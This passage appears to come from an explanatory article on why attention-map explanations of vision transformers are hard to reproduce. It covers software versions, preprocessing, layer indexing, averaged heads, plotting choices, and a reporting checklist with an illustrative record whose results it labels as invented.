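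The two versions of the code also give different scores for the same trained model and images, so comparing methods across papers is risky. The score for rollout changed by 4.4 points and the score for relevance propagation by 7.9. Kurek and colleagues trace both gaps to how the code passes relevance through linear layers. That may explain the gap for relevance propagation, but ordinary rollout does not use relevance, so something else probably differs too.

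Hu and colleagues present smoothing as an add-on for any explanation method. Kurek and colleagues found that it helped most combinations of method and model, but lowered the score for raw attention in DeiT from 44 to 38 per cent. Smoothing also made the segmentation runs take about ten times as long.

Hu and colleagues, who use the word "faithful" in the original title, call an attention module faithful if small changes to the input leave most of its top-ranked positions the same and barely change the model's prediction. Kurek and colleagues point out that this describes robustness more than faithfulness.

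Kurek and colleagues checked two theorems and could not verify either as originally stated. One fails in a borderline case, which they fix by replacing "at most" with "less than". Their corrected version of the other still has an error. Its proof requires the variance of the added noise to exceed two thresholds, but the theorem requires it to be no larger than the greater of the two. As written, the theorem would guarantee robustness with almost no noise.

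### How software changes a map

Two people can run what looks like the same script and still explain different models. TorchVision, the image library of the machine learning framework PyTorch, offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50, with accuracies of 76.13 and 80.86 per cent. A script can specify either set by name or use "DEFAULT". According to PyTorch's documentation, "DEFAULT" loads the best available weights and may change across versions, so the same script could load a different model after an update without any error message. Eriksson and colleagues used the default weights of the time and think different weights probably explain why some of their numbers differ from the original.

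**Preprocessing.** According to the TorchVision documentation, there is no standard way to prepare an image, because the right steps can vary between model families, model variants and even versions of the weights. The library therefore supplies the matching steps with each set of weights. Preprocessing can also misalign a map with the picture. A common recipe resizes the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels. Stretching the resulting map over the whole 256-pixel square misplaces scores near the edge by up to 16 pixels, the width of a patch.

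**Layer numbers.** Python counts from 0, so item 8 in a list of attention matrices belongs to layer 9. But if a program's list of token vectors starts with the model's input, item 8 in that list is the output of layer 8. A paper that combines attention weights with token vectors could easily take them from different layers by mistake.

**Averaged heads.** PyTorch's standard attention layer has an option to return its weights separately for each head or averaged over the heads. Taking the maximum over heads or weighting each head by its own gradient requires the separate weights, which can't be recovered from the average. The rows of the averaged matrix still sum to 1, as they do for a single head, so a reader can't tell from its values that the heads were averaged.

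**Optimized code may not return attention weights.** According to the current documentation, PyTorch's `nn.MultiheadAttention` layer uses optimized attention code when possible. Such code can compute a head's output in small blocks without ever storing the whole attention matrix, so there may be no weights to plot. Researchers then have to switch to an ordinary implementation or compute the weights themselves from the queries and keys. In the forum post *Using hook to get the gradient of attention map in nn.MultiheadAttention*, a PyTorch user describes rewriting the built-in function in Python to reach the gradients of the attention weights. After such a change, the map comes from different code than the original prediction did. The two versions should agree apart from rounding, which researchers can check quickly by comparing their outputs.

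**Scaling and smoothing.** Plotting code commonly rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, which hides differences in strength between maps, as with the faint Grad-CAM map described earlier. There are also different ways to enlarge a 14 × 14 grid to the size of the photograph. Repeating each value shows the patches as squares, while bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring values into smooth shapes that suggest more spatial detail than the map contains.

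### A record for rebuilding a map

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting explanations. It covers the model output being explained, what counts as a feature, and any normalization, clipping, smoothing or recolouring of the scores before plotting. It also includes random seeds, a sanity check, and measures of faithfulness and stability. Their two worked examples use a decision-tree model and a convolutional network. Some items, such as the path between a reference input and the real one, don't apply to attention maps, and no separate item covers the layer or the heads. Wall and colleagues' recommendations cover the layer and the heads, along with the gradient target, the class token and how scores are mapped back to the image grid.

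The record below combines the two lists for the earlier aeroplane photograph, explained with Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method. Its test results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | These patches raised the model's score for "airliner" in this photograph |
| Model | TorchVision ViT-B/16 with the weights named IMAGENET1K_V1 (not DEFAULT); no fine-tuning; dropout off |
| Software | PyTorch 2.4.1 and TorchVision 0.19.1; 32-bit arithmetic on a CPU; script published with the paper |
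| Image | Original file published; shorter side resized to 256 pixels, central 224 × 224 kept, using the steps supplied with the weights |
| Output explained | Score for "airliner" before the softmax; this was the predicted class |
| Attention weights | After the softmax, from layers 1 to 12 (0 to 11 in the code), with all 12 heads separate; optimized attention switched off |
| Combination | Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, average over heads; start from the identity matrix and apply $R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$ from layer 1 to layer 12 |
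| Tokens to patches | Class token's row of $R$ without its own entry; 196 scores placed in a 14 × 14 grid, row by row from the top left |
| Display | Scores divided by the largest; each patch drawn as a square; white at 0, dark red at 1; laid over the cropped image at 50 per cent opacity |
| Selection | Method and layers fixed before plotting; first of 50 photographs chosen at random with seed 7; the other 49 maps published too |
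| Randomness | No random steps in the map; one released model, so stability across refits unknown |
| Sanity check | Rank correlation of 0.06 with the map from the same architecture with random weights |
| Faithfulness | Replacing the 20 highest-scoring patches with grey lowers the score by 4.1; replacing 20 random patches lowers it by 0.8 (average of 100 draws, seed 7) |
| Stability | Average rank correlation of 0.91 with the maps of 20 slightly noisy copies of the image (noise settings and seed in the script) |
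| Known limits | Evidence against "airliner" does not appear; the size of the gradients sets the balance between attention and the residual stream |

Only the selection entry, which is not on Sarpong and Commey's checklist, addresses the problem with the food photographs. With a complete technical description, a reader could rebuild the map from layer 8 exactly but would not learn that the author had rejected the map from layer 10.

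A record is easier to use if the author also publishes some intermediate numbers, because a second team can then find the step where its results start to differ:

1. **Class scores.** If these differ, the cause is probably the weights or the preprocessing.
2. **One attention matrix from an early layer and one from a late layer.** If the class scores match but these don't, the code is probably reading the wrong layer or head, or has averaged the heads.
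3. **The 14 × 14 grid of scores.** If only the grid differs, the gradients, the rule for combining layers or the handling of the class token must have changed.
4. **The finished picture.** If the grid matches, any remaining difference comes from cropping, interpolation or colour.

Small rounding differences are normal at every step, so the comparison must allow for them. If Wang and Wang had published their trained network and the scores behind their heat maps, Eriksson and colleagues could have plotted those scores and checked whether colour scaling alone explained the larger negative areas.
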